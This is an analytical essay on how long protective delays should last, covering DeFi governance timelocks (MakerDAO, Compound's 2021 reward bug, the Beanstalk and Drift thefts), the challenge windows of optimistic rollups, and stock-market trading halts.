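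The delay was 48 hours in March 2023, when an emergency like Wouter's arose. USDC lost its dollar peg because its issuer, Circle, held deposits at the collapsing Silicon Valley Bank. Four days earlier, in *MIP121*, prose11 (2023) had proposed a 72-hour delay because 48 hours seemed too short to respond to an attack. On 11 March, holders received an emergency ballot proposing changes that included a cut in the delay. The changes had to wait 48 hours unless otherwise noted (MakerDAO, *Emergency Parameter Changes*, 2023). Before the 48 hours had passed, the US government had guaranteed the bank's deposits. The episode seems to favour Kunkel, who had told Wouter that anyone who couldn't wait four days couldn't wait two either.

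### Nine days at Compound

Compound's Proposal 62 was a technical adjustment to the COMP rewards that the service paid its users. Lenders and borrowers had always received equal shares, which in some markets meant that people were in effect paid to borrow. The proposal would allow a separate rate for each side. COMP holders approved it by 729,781 votes to none.

- On Wednesday 29 September 2021 it took effect, and some users could suddenly claim far more COMP than they were due. That evening, The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported that they had already taken about 168,000 COMP. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, said that nobody had any means of switching off the payments, and that a change of any kind took seven days.
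- Within hours of the discovery, a member of the community called Arr00 submitted Proposal 63, which would have stopped the COMP rewards until somebody found a proper fix.
- While the repair was on its way, somebody called a public function that refilled the faulty contract from Compound's reserve. That put about $68.8 million more at risk.
- On 6 October, Arr00 cancelled Proposal 63 even though it had won its vote. It would have caused transactions to fail at other services that claim COMP for their users.
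- On 7 October, holders approved Proposal 64, which repaired the bug without this side effect, by 1,037,107 votes to none.
- On 8 October, the repair took effect, nine days after the bug. (Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* gives the Saturday, 9 October, which may only be a difference in time zones.)

Reports of the loss range from $50 million to about $150 million because they count different things. Compound (2021) gave the final position in its digest of 14 October. Users had wrongly claimed 163,000 COMP and returned them, about 200,000 were still missing, and 130,000 had been open to claims but stayed in the contract. At about $300 per COMP, the figures fit together like this:

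| What it counts | COMP | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed by the first evening | 168,000 | $50 million |
| Leshner's first estimate of the worst case | 280,000 | $80 million |
| Wrongly claimed in total, including returns | 363,000 | $109 million |
| Exposed in total, including tokens nobody took | 493,000 | $148 million |
| Still missing on 14 October | 200,000 | $60 million |

Leshner's worst case was too low because it counted only the tokens in the faulty contract that night. The total exposed was about 213,000 COMP higher, worth $68.8 million at $323 each, and the refill explains the difference. The loss was probably about $60 million, minus whatever people returned later. It fell on COMP holders, whose tokens became a smaller share of the total in circulation, rather than on depositors.

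### One wait for changes and repairs

The same process applied to the faulty change and to its repair, and it worked badly for both. Proposal 62's code was public for about a week before it took effect, and no holder voted against it. Like the payment company's setting, the error looked harmless until it went live. Another week in the queue would probably not have exposed it.

The wait for the repair was expensive. Users had claimed 168,000 COMP by the first evening and 363,000 in the end, so more than half of the total was claimed later. This contradicts Kunkel's description of the Compound affair on MakerDAO's call as "mostly over within the first two hours". The later claims were worth about $58 million, or roughly $270,000 for each hour until the repair, though people returned some of the tokens. By comparison, holding back the original proposal for another week would have caused little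 more than a week of slightly odd interest rates.

Shortening the timelock would have helped very little. It accounted for two of the seven days, and review and voting took the other five, so the repair would have taken five days even with no timelock. Compound had no way to act without first holding a vote.

In the weeks afterwards, the community discussed testing and simulating large changes more thoroughly before a vote. This is a sound approach because running a proposal against a copy of the live system reveals errors that reading its code does not. Another member, kevt, suggested a rollback that holders could trigger to reverse a flawed proposal. A rollback suits a short delay because it restores code that has already run for months and so needs much less review than a new repair. A rollback would have stopped the payments but not recovered any tokens.

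### Powers that skip the wait

Compound had a "pause guardian" that, according to OpenZeppelin's audit, could stop new deposits, new loans, transfers and the sale of borrowers' collateral without waiting. It didn't help in 2021 because it couldn't stop payments of COMP rewards. Those rewards began in June 2020, several months after the audit, and nobody had since given the guardian the power to stop them. A service needs to update its emergency powers whenever it adds a feature that could lose money.

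The auditors considered how the guardian might abuse its powers. It couldn't stop users from withdrawing or repaying, but they worried that a dishonest guardian could pause the sale of collateral to protect its own risky bets. They also found a flaw that would have let the guardian block its own replacement. Compound fixed the flaw and removed the guardian's power to restart anything. After that, the guardian could still pause immediately, but only the slower timelock process could undo a pause.

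The usual objection to instant freeze powers is that they put a few people in charge of a service that is supposed to run without anyone in charge. An attacker can also use them. MakerDAO had let holders freeze price feeds and collateral sales by an instant vote, so an attacker with borrowed votes could have frozen collateral sales while prices fell. After somebody used flash-borrowed MKR in a vote in October 2020, MakerDAO's *Executive Vote* of 30 October removed both powers and raised the delay to 72 hours. MakerDAO's *Maker DsChief 1.2 Governance Security Update Requires MKR Holder Actions* (2020) explains that the developers then proposed a new voting contract that made it impossible to borrow, vote and repay in one step, and planned to restore the instant freezes with it.

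Pausing can hurt honest users as well. Proposal 63 was a pause in all but name, and 162,221 votes went against it.

An attacker can do less damage with a narrower power. After the USDC crisis, MakerDAO's *Emergency PSM Changes* (2023) proposed a breaker that skips the delay but can only set the debt ceiling of a type of collateral to zero. The ceiling limits how much DAI people can create against that collateral. An attacker who captured the breaker could stop new lending but couldn't take anybody's money.

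Repairs to secret flaws need a different exemption. If the code for a repair sits in a public queue for two days, thieves can read it and find the flaw. MakerDAO uses a "dark fix", in which its engineers publish only a fingerprint of the repair, trusted outsiders who have read the code vouch for it, and the code becomes visible when it runs. The delay still applies, but users lose most of its benefit because they can't decide whether to leave over a change they can't read. On the call in February 2020, the participants couldn't agree on who the trusted outsiders should be. A dark fix would not have helped Compound, because the people claiming the tokens had already found the flaw.

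*Legitimate Overrides*, a dataset that accompanies a paper by Elem and Talmon, puts some numbers on the trade-off. It covers 705 thefts and failures from 2016 to 2026 and 137 interventions. The median time to contain an incident was about 30 minutes where a small group of the service's own staff held the keys, about 90 minutes for elected or appointed councils, and days for a vote of token holders. The accompanying model adds up the cost of each arrangement m:

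expected cost(m) = centralization cost(m) + Σ Pr[h] · (time(m) · damage rate(h) + disruption(m))

The sum is over possible hacks h, each with probability Pr[h]. The first term is the burden of giving somebody the power, which a service bears even in years without a hack. At Compound's average rate of $270,000 an hour, the later claims would have been limited to about $135,000 if staff had acted after 30 minutes and about $405,000 if a council had acted, compared with $58 million under the vote. If such a bug has a 1% chance of happening each year, an instant pause is worth nearly $580,000 a year, before counting any disruption it causes.

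Nobody knows how to weigh that against the drawbacks of centralization, which have no agreed measure, and the dataset's compiler asks readers for suggestions. The comparison between groups is also rough, because services with staff on call may differ from the others in many ways and a few very large cases dominate the totals. The share of successful interventions rose from 10.9% in 2024 to 82.5% in 2025, more likely because of a handful of incidents than because the whole industry improved in a year. Still, the gap between half an hour and several days is so large that it would probably remain with better data.

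### Thefts with no wait after the decision

Compound's users might conclude from 2021 that timelocks do more harm than good. Two robberies suggest otherwise.

Beanstalk, which ran another dollar-linked coin, had an emergency procedure that let a two-thirds majority pass a proposal one day after its publication. In April 2022 an attacker published a proposal that sent Beanstalk's funds to himself and waited the required day. He then took flash loans of about $1 billion, used them to obtain the two-thirds majority, passed the proposal and repaid the loans in a single transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $80 million. The attack was close to the one Zoltu had described in 2019, with borrowed money in place of the $20 million.

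Beanstalk therefore did have a delay, but it ran before the vote. The proposal had no support at that stage, so it looked like the many that go nowhere and attracted too little attention. The alarming event was the sudden majority, and there was no delay after it. By the military handbook's reasoning about walls and sensors, a barrier is useful only if it comes after the alarm. Even a one-day wait after the vote would have given Beanstalk's team a chance to react, provided that somebody had the power to cancel.

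Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $280 million on 1 April 2026, according to Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack*. The law firm Crowell & Moring puts the theft at $285 million and attributes it to North Korean actors. A council of five people controlled the exchange's most powerful functions, and any two of them could approve a change. The security firm BlockSec found that the council had a timelock of zero, so an approved change took effect immediately.

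The attackers prepared for weeks. According to Drift, as reported by Protos, they probably tricked council members into approving transactions in advance, using a Solana feature that lets one person sign a transaction and another submit it later. The preparations were visible on the blockchain from 23 March. Drift replaced its council on 27 March after a change of membership, but by 30 March the attackers effectively had two of the new council's five approvals as well. On 1 April they used these to take over the administrator's role within minutes. They then introduced a worthless asset, removed the withdrawal limits and emptied the exchange.

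A timelock would have delayed the change of administrator and let the other three members see it before it took effect. They could have cancelled it only if someone was watching the queue, and the preparations had already gone unnoticed for nine days. A delay of an hour or two might have been too short. The investigator ZachXBT complained that Circle had six hours during the American working day to freeze stolen USDC and did not, although the theft was already public.

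A council that can act instantly can also repair a bug instantly, which would have helped Compound in 2021. Drift could have combined instant action with a delay by letting its council pause the exchange immediately but making any change of administrator wait several days, since such changes are rarely urgent.

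## The seven-day challenge window in optimistic rollups

A timelock delays decisions that people have made, and similar code can delay claims that computers post automatically, as in the week-long wait to withdraw money from an optimistic rollup.

A rollup is a blockchain that processes transactions cheaply on its own computers and posts the results to Ethereum, a larger and more expensive chain. A user who wants to spend $1,000 on a rollup locks the money in an Ethereum contract called the bridge. When she wants it back, somebody has to establish that she still owns it. Rerunning all the rollup's transactions on Ethereum would eliminate the savings, so the rollup's operator regularly posts a short claim about who owns what, backed by a deposit.

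An "optimistic" rollup treats each claim as true unless somebody disputes it within a set period, the challenge window. Anyone who recomputes the results and finds a claim is false can start a fraud proof, a dispute in which the two sides take turns posting moves on Ethereum until its contracts can settle who is right. The losing side forfeits its deposit.

Withdrawals wait because the bridge can't take money back after paying it out. A claim goes through if nobody disputes it before the window closes, so an undisputed false claim could let a thief empty the bridge. Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, put the value on the three leading optimistic rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, at over $30 billion in February 2025.

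### A dispute takes hours

A dispute on Optimism's system would fit into nine hours if both sides moved promptly. It takes about 70 moves, one of which needs up to three hours of computing, while the rest usually take less than five minutes each. Many people nevertheless think that a dispute needs the full seven days, and that faster disputes would therefore allow a shorter wait. *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, published by L2BEAT, an organisation that tracks and rates rollups, calls this the biggest misconception about the window.

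A cheat has no reason to move promptly, so the larger systems give each side its own clock, as in chess. Each clock runs only while its owner has to move, so a cheat who stalls uses up his own time.

The window has to outlast censorship, in which an attacker keeps the honest side's moves off Ethereum. Ethereum's validators take turns proposing blocks of transactions and vote on which blocks count. If a majority of them collude, they can discard every block that contains a challenger's move. They can then steal from an optimistic rollup by blocking the challenger's moves until her time runs out. They can't steal money in an ordinary Ethereum account, because spending it takes the owner's signature.

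### One day, five days and one day

L2BEAT reconstructed the seven days as a timeline for such an attack:

1. During the first 24 hours, people notice that a majority of validators is censoring.
2. Over the next five days, Ethereum's developers and users organise and activate a fork, a change to the chain's rules, that takes away the censors' stakes.
3. The challenger then has one day left on her clock to complete the dispute.

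In terms of P > D + R, L2BEAT's sketch allots one day to detection and six to reaction. L2BEAT knew of no earlier discussion that had worked out the details. In *Optimistic Rollups Challenging Periods Reimagined*, the research firm Three Sigma had also looked for a solid justification for the seven days and found none.

The best evidence for the timeline is in Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's *I think it's ok to allow stage 1 rollups shorter withdrawal windows* (2025). According to Buterin, Ethereum's fastest emergency fork, in 2016, took six days from start to finish. The fastest response is an odd basis for a worst-case estimate. One reader replied to L2BEAT that seven days seems somewhat arbitrary because the DAO fork, also in 2016, took nearly a month.

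The six-day fork, though, was a technical repair during an attack that was slowing the network. The DAO fork reversed a theft from an investment fund, and Ethereum's users disagreed bitterly about whether to do that at all. A fork against censors would probably fall somewhere between the two. Buterin points out that the honest minority can shut out the censors without a full change of rules, which is quicker, but he also expects the attackers to try to disrupt the discussion.

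On a call of the L2 Interop Working Group (2025), a group of rollup developers, several people doubted that Ethereum could reliably fork within five days. One thought that a window meant to protect against majority attacks should probably be much longer than seven days. Others suggested drills in which the community would simulate censorship and see how long it took to coordinate. A drill wouldn't reproduce the panic or the money at stake, but it would take fairly few resources and give a second estimate of R.

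An attacker can also disrupt the timeline without slowing any of its steps. He might repeat the attack after the fork, when the challenger's clock has nearly run out. Or he might delay each of her roughly 35 moves by about five hours, which adds up to seven days without a single long outage. Somebody would then have to recognise the attack from a series of short gaps, and L2BEAT's timeline allows only a day for that.

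### Five days for the first stage

L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* rates rollups by how far they have moved from control by a few people (Stage 0) to control by code alone (Stage 2). A Stage 1 rollup has a Security Council that can change the rollup's contracts immediately. L2BEAT requires the council to have at least eight members and a 75% majority. Stages 1 and 2 both used to require a challenge window of at least seven days.

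L2BEAT cut the minimum challenge window for Stage 1 rollups to five days on 30 April 2026, according to *Methodology & Framework*, the index of its discussion forum. The argument is that users of these rollups already accept the risk that attackers who capture three quarters of the council could steal their funds, and that this is more likely than a majority of validators attacking Ethereum. Stage 2 rollups are meant to be safe without users having to trust a council, so their minimum stays at seven days.

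With majority attacks excluded, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* allows one day for an attacker who bribes block proposers and four days for network failures, such as software bugs or floods of junk traffic. L2BEAT set the four days at eight times the length of the worst failure in Ethereum's history. In 2016 a fault split the chain in two, and most users took about 12 hours to get back onto the correct side.

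Adding the two periods is sound, because an attacker could disrupt the network for four days and then pay bribes only on the last day. The factor of eight is harder to justify. L2BEAT wanted to leave room for attacks worse than any so far, but a factor of four would give a three-day window and a factor of twelve a seven-day one, and the network's history gives no reason to prefer any of the three.

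Buterin had used the same 12-hour figure to argue for a window of one or two days. If the window is one day, and the only challenger sleeps for eight hours just as a false claim appears and then the chain fails for 12, she still has four hours left to respond. He concedes that one day is too short for a newcomer to set up the software and trust it enough to deposit 3,600 ether, or for six of eight council members to respond to a bug. He would let any one council member extend the wait to seven days or longer.

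### Why nobody minimises expected cost here

All of these arguments are for a window long enough to outlast some bad scenario, and none compares the cost of the wait with the chance of that scenario. The cost formula can at least show how small the chance must be for a shorter window to be worthwhile. Suppose a rollup holds $10 billion, $20 million a day leaves through the bridge, and the cost of capital is 5% a year. Shortening the window from seven days to five then saves users about $2 million a year. The cut is worthwhile unless it raises the yearly chance of losing the $10 billion by more than 1 in 5,000.

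Nobody can say whether it does. Ethereum has never had a majority attack, so there is no data for fitting a detection curve, and a record of about ten years is too short to detect a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year. An attacker would also choose when to strike, so past frequencies would be a poor guide even if they existed. Reasoning from the worst case avoids the need for a probability, but the answer then depends almost entirely on which worst case somebody chooses. This is how Buterin arrived at one or two days and L2BEAT at five from the same 12-hour failure.

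### Bribing the block proposers

The one-day allowance for bribery does have a model behind it. Whoever proposes a block decides which transactions go in. A challenger offers the proposer a fee to include her move, and an attacker can offer slightly more to leave it out. He has to do so in every block until the window closes, whereas she pays only once, when her move gets in. If his budget is A and the window contains n blocks, he can afford about A/n per block, so she wins by offering more than

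fee = A / n

Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds. Against an attacker willing to spend $10 billion, the fees in L2BEAT's *Cont*, a discussion post that preceded the change, come out as follows (the five-day row applies the same formula):

| Window | Blocks | Fee the challenger must offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 300 | $33 million |
| 24 hours | 7,200 | $1.39 million |
| 5 days | 36,000 | $278,000 |
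| 7 days | 50,400 | $200,000 |

Lengthening the window from an hour to a day saves the challenger about $32 million, and the last two days of the seven save her about $80,000. For its final rule, L2BEAT assumed an attacker with $100 billion. Against that attacker, a one-day window requires a fee of about $14 million, which L2BEAT considered acceptable.

The table assumes that the challenger needs to get only one transaction through, because a rollup could be built to extend the window to seven days as soon as anyone files a challenge. Berger and colleagues modelled the whole dispute instead. Suppose the challenger has a budget B and needs to get m moves into n blocks, and the attacker sees each of her offers before he bids. He can always win if

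A ≥ B(n − m + 1) / m

and she can always win if his budget is any smaller. The proof is short:

1. If she offers B/m in every block, she can afford all m moves. To stop her, he has to outbid her in at least n − m + 1 blocks, which costs him B(n − m + 1)/m. If he has less than that, she wins.
2. If he has that much, he matches every offer of B/m or less and lets any higher offer through. She can't pay more than B/m for m different moves without exceeding B, so she loses.

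For Arbitrum, Berger and colleagues assumed a challenge window of 50,000 blocks (about a week), a dispute of 60 moves and a possible theft of roughly $10 billion. Under these assumptions, the challenger needs about $12 million, or $200,000 a move.

She needs less money in two variants of the model. The first accounts for the roughly 2% of proposers who use standard software, which picks the transactions that pay most per unit of computing. To crowd her out of one of those blocks, the attacker has to fill the whole block at her price, which costs about 60 times her fee, so her budget falls to $5.6 million. In the second, which resembles a proposed change to Ethereum called FOCIL, around 20 people can each put her move on a list for the block. The attacker would have to bribe all of them, and she would need less than $1 million.

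By the same formula, with 60 moves and no help from either variant, she needs about $17 million for a five-day window and $84 million for a one-day window. Cutting the window from seven days to five is cheap by this measure, but cutting it to one day is not, unless a first challenge extends the window.

### What the bribery model leaves out

The challenger can recover her deposit but never her fees. An attacker can multiply those fees by posting many false claims at once, and a member of L2BEAT warned on the working group's November call that an attacker could post 1,000. The attacker's budget may also exceed the value of the rollup's holdings if he has bet that the price of ether will fall.

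Felten, one of the paper's authors, made the most telling criticism on the L2 Interop Working Group's call a month later. The model assumes that every proposer sees the challenger's transaction, but a determined attacker could flood her internet connection or manipulate the lists of pending transactions so that hers drops out. Felten thought it might be impossible to guarantee inclusion within 24 hours at any price. If he is right, the safety of a five-day window depends on the four-day allowance for network failures, which nobody has modelled.

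L2BEAT had earlier tried a different calculation, in which 99% of proposers refuse the challenger's moves whatever she pays. Each block then has a 1% chance of including a move, and it takes 916 blocks, or about three hours, to be 99.99% sure of getting one in. Thirty-five moves need about four and a half days, so the number of moves matters in this case. A reader proposed a design with only four moves for each side, which would need about 12 hours.

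All these models assume that somebody is able and willing to object. On 16 August 2024, after bugs turned up in Optimism's proof system, the Optimism Foundation switched it off and went back to accepting claims from a trusted party. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes how the foundation could abuse that fallback by bribing four of the 13 council members to do nothing, posting a false claim, waiting seven days and taking the money. A longer window wouldn't help, because the council needs ten votes to stop it and only nine members would be left.

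### Arbitrum's missing fifteen hours

Arbitrum's window was also meant to last seven days, but it lasts about 6.4. Its contracts set the window at 45,818 Ethereum blocks, which would take a week at 13.2 seconds each. Since Ethereum changed how it chooses block proposers in 2022, a block has taken 12 seconds, so the window ends about 15 hours sooner.

The developers planned to correct this in the new dispute system they launched in February 2025, but the release didn't include the correction. Arbitrum was then in breach of L2BEAT's seven-day rule. L2BEAT let it keep its Stage 1 rating because a shorter minimum was already under discussion. The minimum is now five days, which Arbitrum meets.

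A delay counted in blocks changes length when the chain's block time changes. Arbitrum's guide for people launching their own chains, *Customizable challenge period*, still describes 45,818 blocks as about one week and 30,000 blocks as about four and a half days, though they now last about 6.4 and 4.2 days. If Ethereum halved its block time, Arbitrum's window would shrink to 3.2 days without any change to its settings.

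### Who pays for the wait

Almost all users avoid the week-long wait by going through liquidity providers. For a fee, a provider pays the user on Ethereum immediately and collects the money through the bridge later.

The fee can be much larger than the interest providers forgo. Hart, from the bridging service Across, wrote in reply to Buterin that when $10 million more is leaving a rollup than arriving, providers charge 2% or more to lock up their money for seven days. Interest at 5% a year would come to about 0.1%. The rest seems to compensate providers for being unable to take other business that week, without knowing what they will miss. Hart guessed that fees would reach at most about 0.25% with a one-day window and 0.02% with a one-hour window.

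Greg Markou of Sprinter, which also moves money between chains, gave a much lower figure of 0.005% to 0.1% for ordinary transfers, and expected a one-day window to cut providers' fees by only 20 to 30%. The two are describing different conditions. When as much money arrives as leaves, nobody has to use the slow bridge, so the length of the window hardly matters. When all the money flows one way, a one-day window cuts the cost of waiting to about a seventh. These are traders' impressions, and several people in the discussions asked for a proper comparison of fees across chains.

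The wait can also make users less safe, because many avoid it by using bridges run by a small group of people who could lose or steal the money. Ellie Davidson argued on the November call that these users don't get the security the seven days are meant to provide. This is a strong argument for a shorter window on rollups where it holds, but it depends on cheaper providers winning those users over, which nobody has shown.

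### Replacing the wait with a proof

A validity proof is a cryptographic proof that a claim follows from the rollup's transactions. A contract on Ethereum can check it quickly. The bridge pays nothing until it has a proof, whereas an optimistic rollup's bridge pays by default if the window expires without a successful challenge. If a censor blocks the proof, withdrawals are late but nobody loses money, so the window no longer has to outlast the censor. Buterin expects such proofs to cut withdrawal times to between 10 and 60 minutes.

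Producing the proofs is still expensive, and a software bug could let a false claim pass. Buterin therefore favours requiring two of three systems to agree, one of them using fraud proofs. The seven-day wait would then apply only if the two faster systems disagreed.

Base adopted a version of this in May 2026 with an upgrade called Azul, which uses two proof systems. One produces validity proofs, and the other relies on sealed hardware that attests to the result. According to The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization*, either is enough to finalise a claim, but a withdrawal can take as little as one day if both agree. A withdrawal with only one proof took seven days until 25 June 2026, when Base cut the wait to five. Base had worried, much as L2BEAT did, that a false claim could become final under its old system if challengers couldn't pay for every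 dispute.

Arbitrum One still relies on fraud proofs, and Arbitrum gives its challenge window as 6.4 days. OP Mainnet, Optimism's main chain, had a seven-day window when L2BEAT changed its rule. Optimism's release notes for July 2026 list an upgrade that replaced one version of the chain's fraud proofs with another. Optimism has also announced a partnership with Succinct, which makes validity proofs, to remove the challenge window.

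## How long to halt trading after a market fall

A stock exchange that halts trading after a steep fall delays everyone's orders, for anywhere from a few seconds to the rest of the day. Detection takes almost no time, because a computer compares a share index with the previous day's close and stops trading when the fall reaches a set size. The halt therefore only has to last longer than R, which here is the time traders, brokers and banks need to respond.

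### What a halt is meant to buy

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6%. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady investigated, and the Brady Commission's *Brady Report* (1988) recommended "circuit breakers", which are trading halts that exchanges plan in advance and apply together. The Commission expected them to bring three benefits:

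- Brokers and clearing houses (firms that guarantee payment between buyers and sellers) get time to settle up and check that everyone is solvent.
- Traders get time to think, and exchanges can publicise how far sell orders outnumber buy orders, which may attract bargain hunters.
- Large investors learn beforehand that they can't count on selling huge amounts quickly, so fewer of them adopt strategies that rely on it.

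Large investors only need to know that a halt may come, so the length matters mainly for solvency checks and for finding buyers.

Halts also do harm, because nobody can see a current price and people who need to sell or hedge (take a position that offsets a possible loss) can't. The Commission accepted this but pointed out that trading had broken down in October 1987 anyway. Orders had clogged the exchange's computers, phone lines had jammed, and individual markets had closed without warning the others. That is a good argument for planning halts, but it doesn't help with choosing their length, and the Commission's discussion of circuit breakers didn't propose one.

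### From two hours to fifteen minutes

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a group of US financial regulators, suggested the first halt lengths in May 1988. Trading would stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, hoped the rule would never be used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*. The group's later history of the rules (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1998) explains why the halts exist but not why they lasted one and two hours.

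| Adopted | Fall that stops trading | Length of halt | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 or 400 points (about 12% or 19%) | 1 or 2 hours | Planned halts are better than chaotic ones |
| July 1996 | 250 or 400 points (by then 4.5% or 7%) | 30 minutes or 1 hour | Better technology and more capacity |
| January 1997 | 350 or 550 points | 30 minutes or 1 hour | The Dow had risen |
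| April 1998 | 10%, 20% or 30% | 1 hour, 2 hours or the rest of the day | Halts should be for historic falls only |
| May 2012 | 7%, 13% or 20% | 15 minutes, 15 minutes or the rest of the day | Faster markets, and a crash that missed the old triggers |

Halts late in the day had different lengths under most of these rules.

In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, agreed with the New York Stock Exchange that traders no longer needed as much time to learn of a big price move and respond to it (SEC 1996, the approval order). No market-wide halt had happened yet, so they could not base this judgement on experience of one. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that some investors had complained that the rules were too restrictive.

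The 2012 change followed the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell by more than 9% and most of the loss reversed within about 20 minutes. The fall never reached the 10% needed to halt trading, and according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers* (2020), the consensus was that a halt would have been better. An advisory committee then recommended shorter halts, as the SEC (2011) noted when publishing the exchanges' proposals. The exchanges argued that 15 minutes was enough for people to assess a serious fall and place orders, because trading had become so automated. The SEC (2012) asked whether trading should take longer to reopen after a 13% fall, perhaps 30 minutes. CME Group, which runs a large futures exchange, answered that halts should be as short as operationally practicable, and the halt stayed at 15 minutes. The SEC made the rules permanent in a 2022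 order.

News and orders travel faster than they did in 1988, which is a good reason to shorten the halt. But that doesn't justify choosing 15 minutes over 10 or 25, and neither the exchanges nor the SEC seems to have measured how long a large fund takes to decide to buy.

Halts may have been shortened partly because credit checks became quicker. In October 1987 there were rumours that clearing houses had failed, and checking such rumours takes hours. By 1998, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, trades settled faster and clearing houses shared information about their members' risks. An hour was therefore less necessary for checking who was solvent, though finding buyers might still take as long as before.

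The end of the trading day also limits how long a halt can last. Under the 2012 rules, a fall of 7% or 13% doesn't stop trading after 3:25 p.m., because the exchanges didn't want to disrupt the normal close at 4 p.m. Waiting becomes much more harmful once it runs into the close, as it did for the payment company with a payroll deadline. Several commenters objected that a sudden fall at 3:30 wouldn't halt trading unless it reached 20%.

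### The halts of October 1997

The first market-wide trading halt came on 27 October 1997, during financial turmoil in Asia. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.5%, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. When trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes. At 3:30 it was down 550 points, which triggered a one-hour halt and closed the market half an hour early.

The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), for which staff interviewed traders at twelve broker-dealers and three mutual fund groups, describes the 30-minute halt as "benign but of little utility". No firm had a cash problem, and most trading staff just waited. Shares then reopened quickly, with 90% of the S&P 500 companies (500 large American firms) on the New York exchange trading again within seven minutes, compared with 14 minutes on an ordinary morning four days earlier.

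A different length wouldn't have made this halt more useful. The market had fallen by as much on 11 other days since 1945, and nothing had broken down that needed time to repair. The problem was the trigger, which the exchanges had set in points, so a smaller percentage fall was enough to halt trading as the Dow rose.

The early close drew more complaints. One firm lost over $1 million because it couldn't close out an options position, and the staff thought such losses could be far larger on a day when many options expire. In December, CNNfn's *NYSE eases breakers a bit* (1997) reported that the exchange's directors had voted to cut the 550-point halt from an hour to 30 minutes, though a trigger after 3 p.m. would still end trading for the day.

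In April 1998, new rules raised the triggers and brought back the one- and two-hour halts for falls early in the day. Regulators fully explained the higher triggers but not the longer halts. A plausible reason for the longer halts is that a 10% fall is much more likely than a 4.5% fall to leave somebody unable to pay.

### Rushing to sell before the market closes

The prospect of a trading halt can make a market fall worse. If traders expect the market to close, some will sell while they can, which pushes prices towards the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect. It would mean that a halt rule can do harm even on days when trading is not halted.

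Almost all the firms that SEC staff interviewed thought the 550-point trigger had acted as a magnet, drawing prices down towards it. S&P 500 shares fell by 0.01% a minute that morning, by 0.03% a minute in the hour and a half before the 350-point halt, and by 0.10% a minute after it. But the fall didn't speed up steadily as the Dow neared a 550-point loss. The evidence is weaker still for the 350-point trigger. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of it and then recovered about 70 points. The staff concluded that one event couldn't show whether the triggers had this effect, because prices might have fallen just as fast without any rule.

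China had a worse experience in January 2016. A fall of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% ended the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both levels. On 7 January it reached both again within half an hour of opening, and once trading resumed after the first halt, it took only a minute or two to reach 7%. The regulator suspended the rule that night, citing a magnet effect.

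China's two triggers were only two percentage points apart, and the American ones in 1997 were less than three apart. In both cases, traders knew after the shorter halt that a small further fall would stop them from selling until the next day, which gave them an obvious reason to sell first. Still, Chinese shares had other reasons to fall. A ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and on 11 January, with no halt rule in force, the market fell by about 5% again.

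*An experimental study of circuit breakers* compared nine laboratory markets, some with a rule that closed the market, some with a temporary halt and some with no interruption. Participants traded earlier when a closure was possible, but neither rule changed how far prices differed from the assets' underlying value.

Klement suggests another mechanism in *Circuit breakers as strange attractors*, in which panicking traders push prices towards the trigger because they want the pause. He draws on work by Chen and colleagues (2023), but his explanation of the traders' motives is speculation. If he were right, a short halt would attract traders as much as a long one, which doesn't seem to match what happened in the United States in 1997.

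The evidence for a magnet effect is strongest when the next halt would end the trading day. That is a reason to keep most halts short and space the triggers well apart, as the 2012 rules do. In January 1998, the SEC told Congress that the mere possibility of an early close creates uncertainty.

### Four halts in ten days

The 2012 rules had their test in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days.

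| Date | Trading stopped at | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| Thursday 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| Monday 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after the open | 12% |
| Wednesday 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed lower than when trading stopped. That doesn't by itself mean the halts failed, because they are meant to give buyers time to appear, not to hold prices up. The exchanges, which had written the rules, reviewed the episode with trading firms and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm and that 15 minutes was appropriate (*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021)).

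Academic studies are mostly favourable too, though they disagree about the minutes after reopening. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, which uses detailed trade and quote data, found that on average returns stabilised, trading became cheaper and selling pressure eased after the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that, relative to a control group, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened immediately after reopening, but trading volume also rose and people bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Both results could be true if trading conditions were worse at first and then improved.

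The first of these studies also found that traders held back just before the halts instead of rushing to sell, which counts against a magnet effect. This is a weak test, however, because three of the halts came within six minutes of the open, leaving little time for a rush. On 16 March, most companies in the index hadn't finished their opening auctions. Investors had also had all of Sunday evening to absorb the Federal Reserve's cut in interest rates to nearly zero, so another 15 minutes can't have given them much more time to think.

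This evidence doesn't show whether 15 minutes is the best length, because every halt in 2020 lasted 15 minutes. Researchers could compare halts with no halts, but not with halts of 5 or 30 minutes. Microsoft could test different waits on thousands of machines, but American exchanges had only six market-wide halts between 1988 and March 2020, totaling about two hours. That is too little data to find the best length by experiment.

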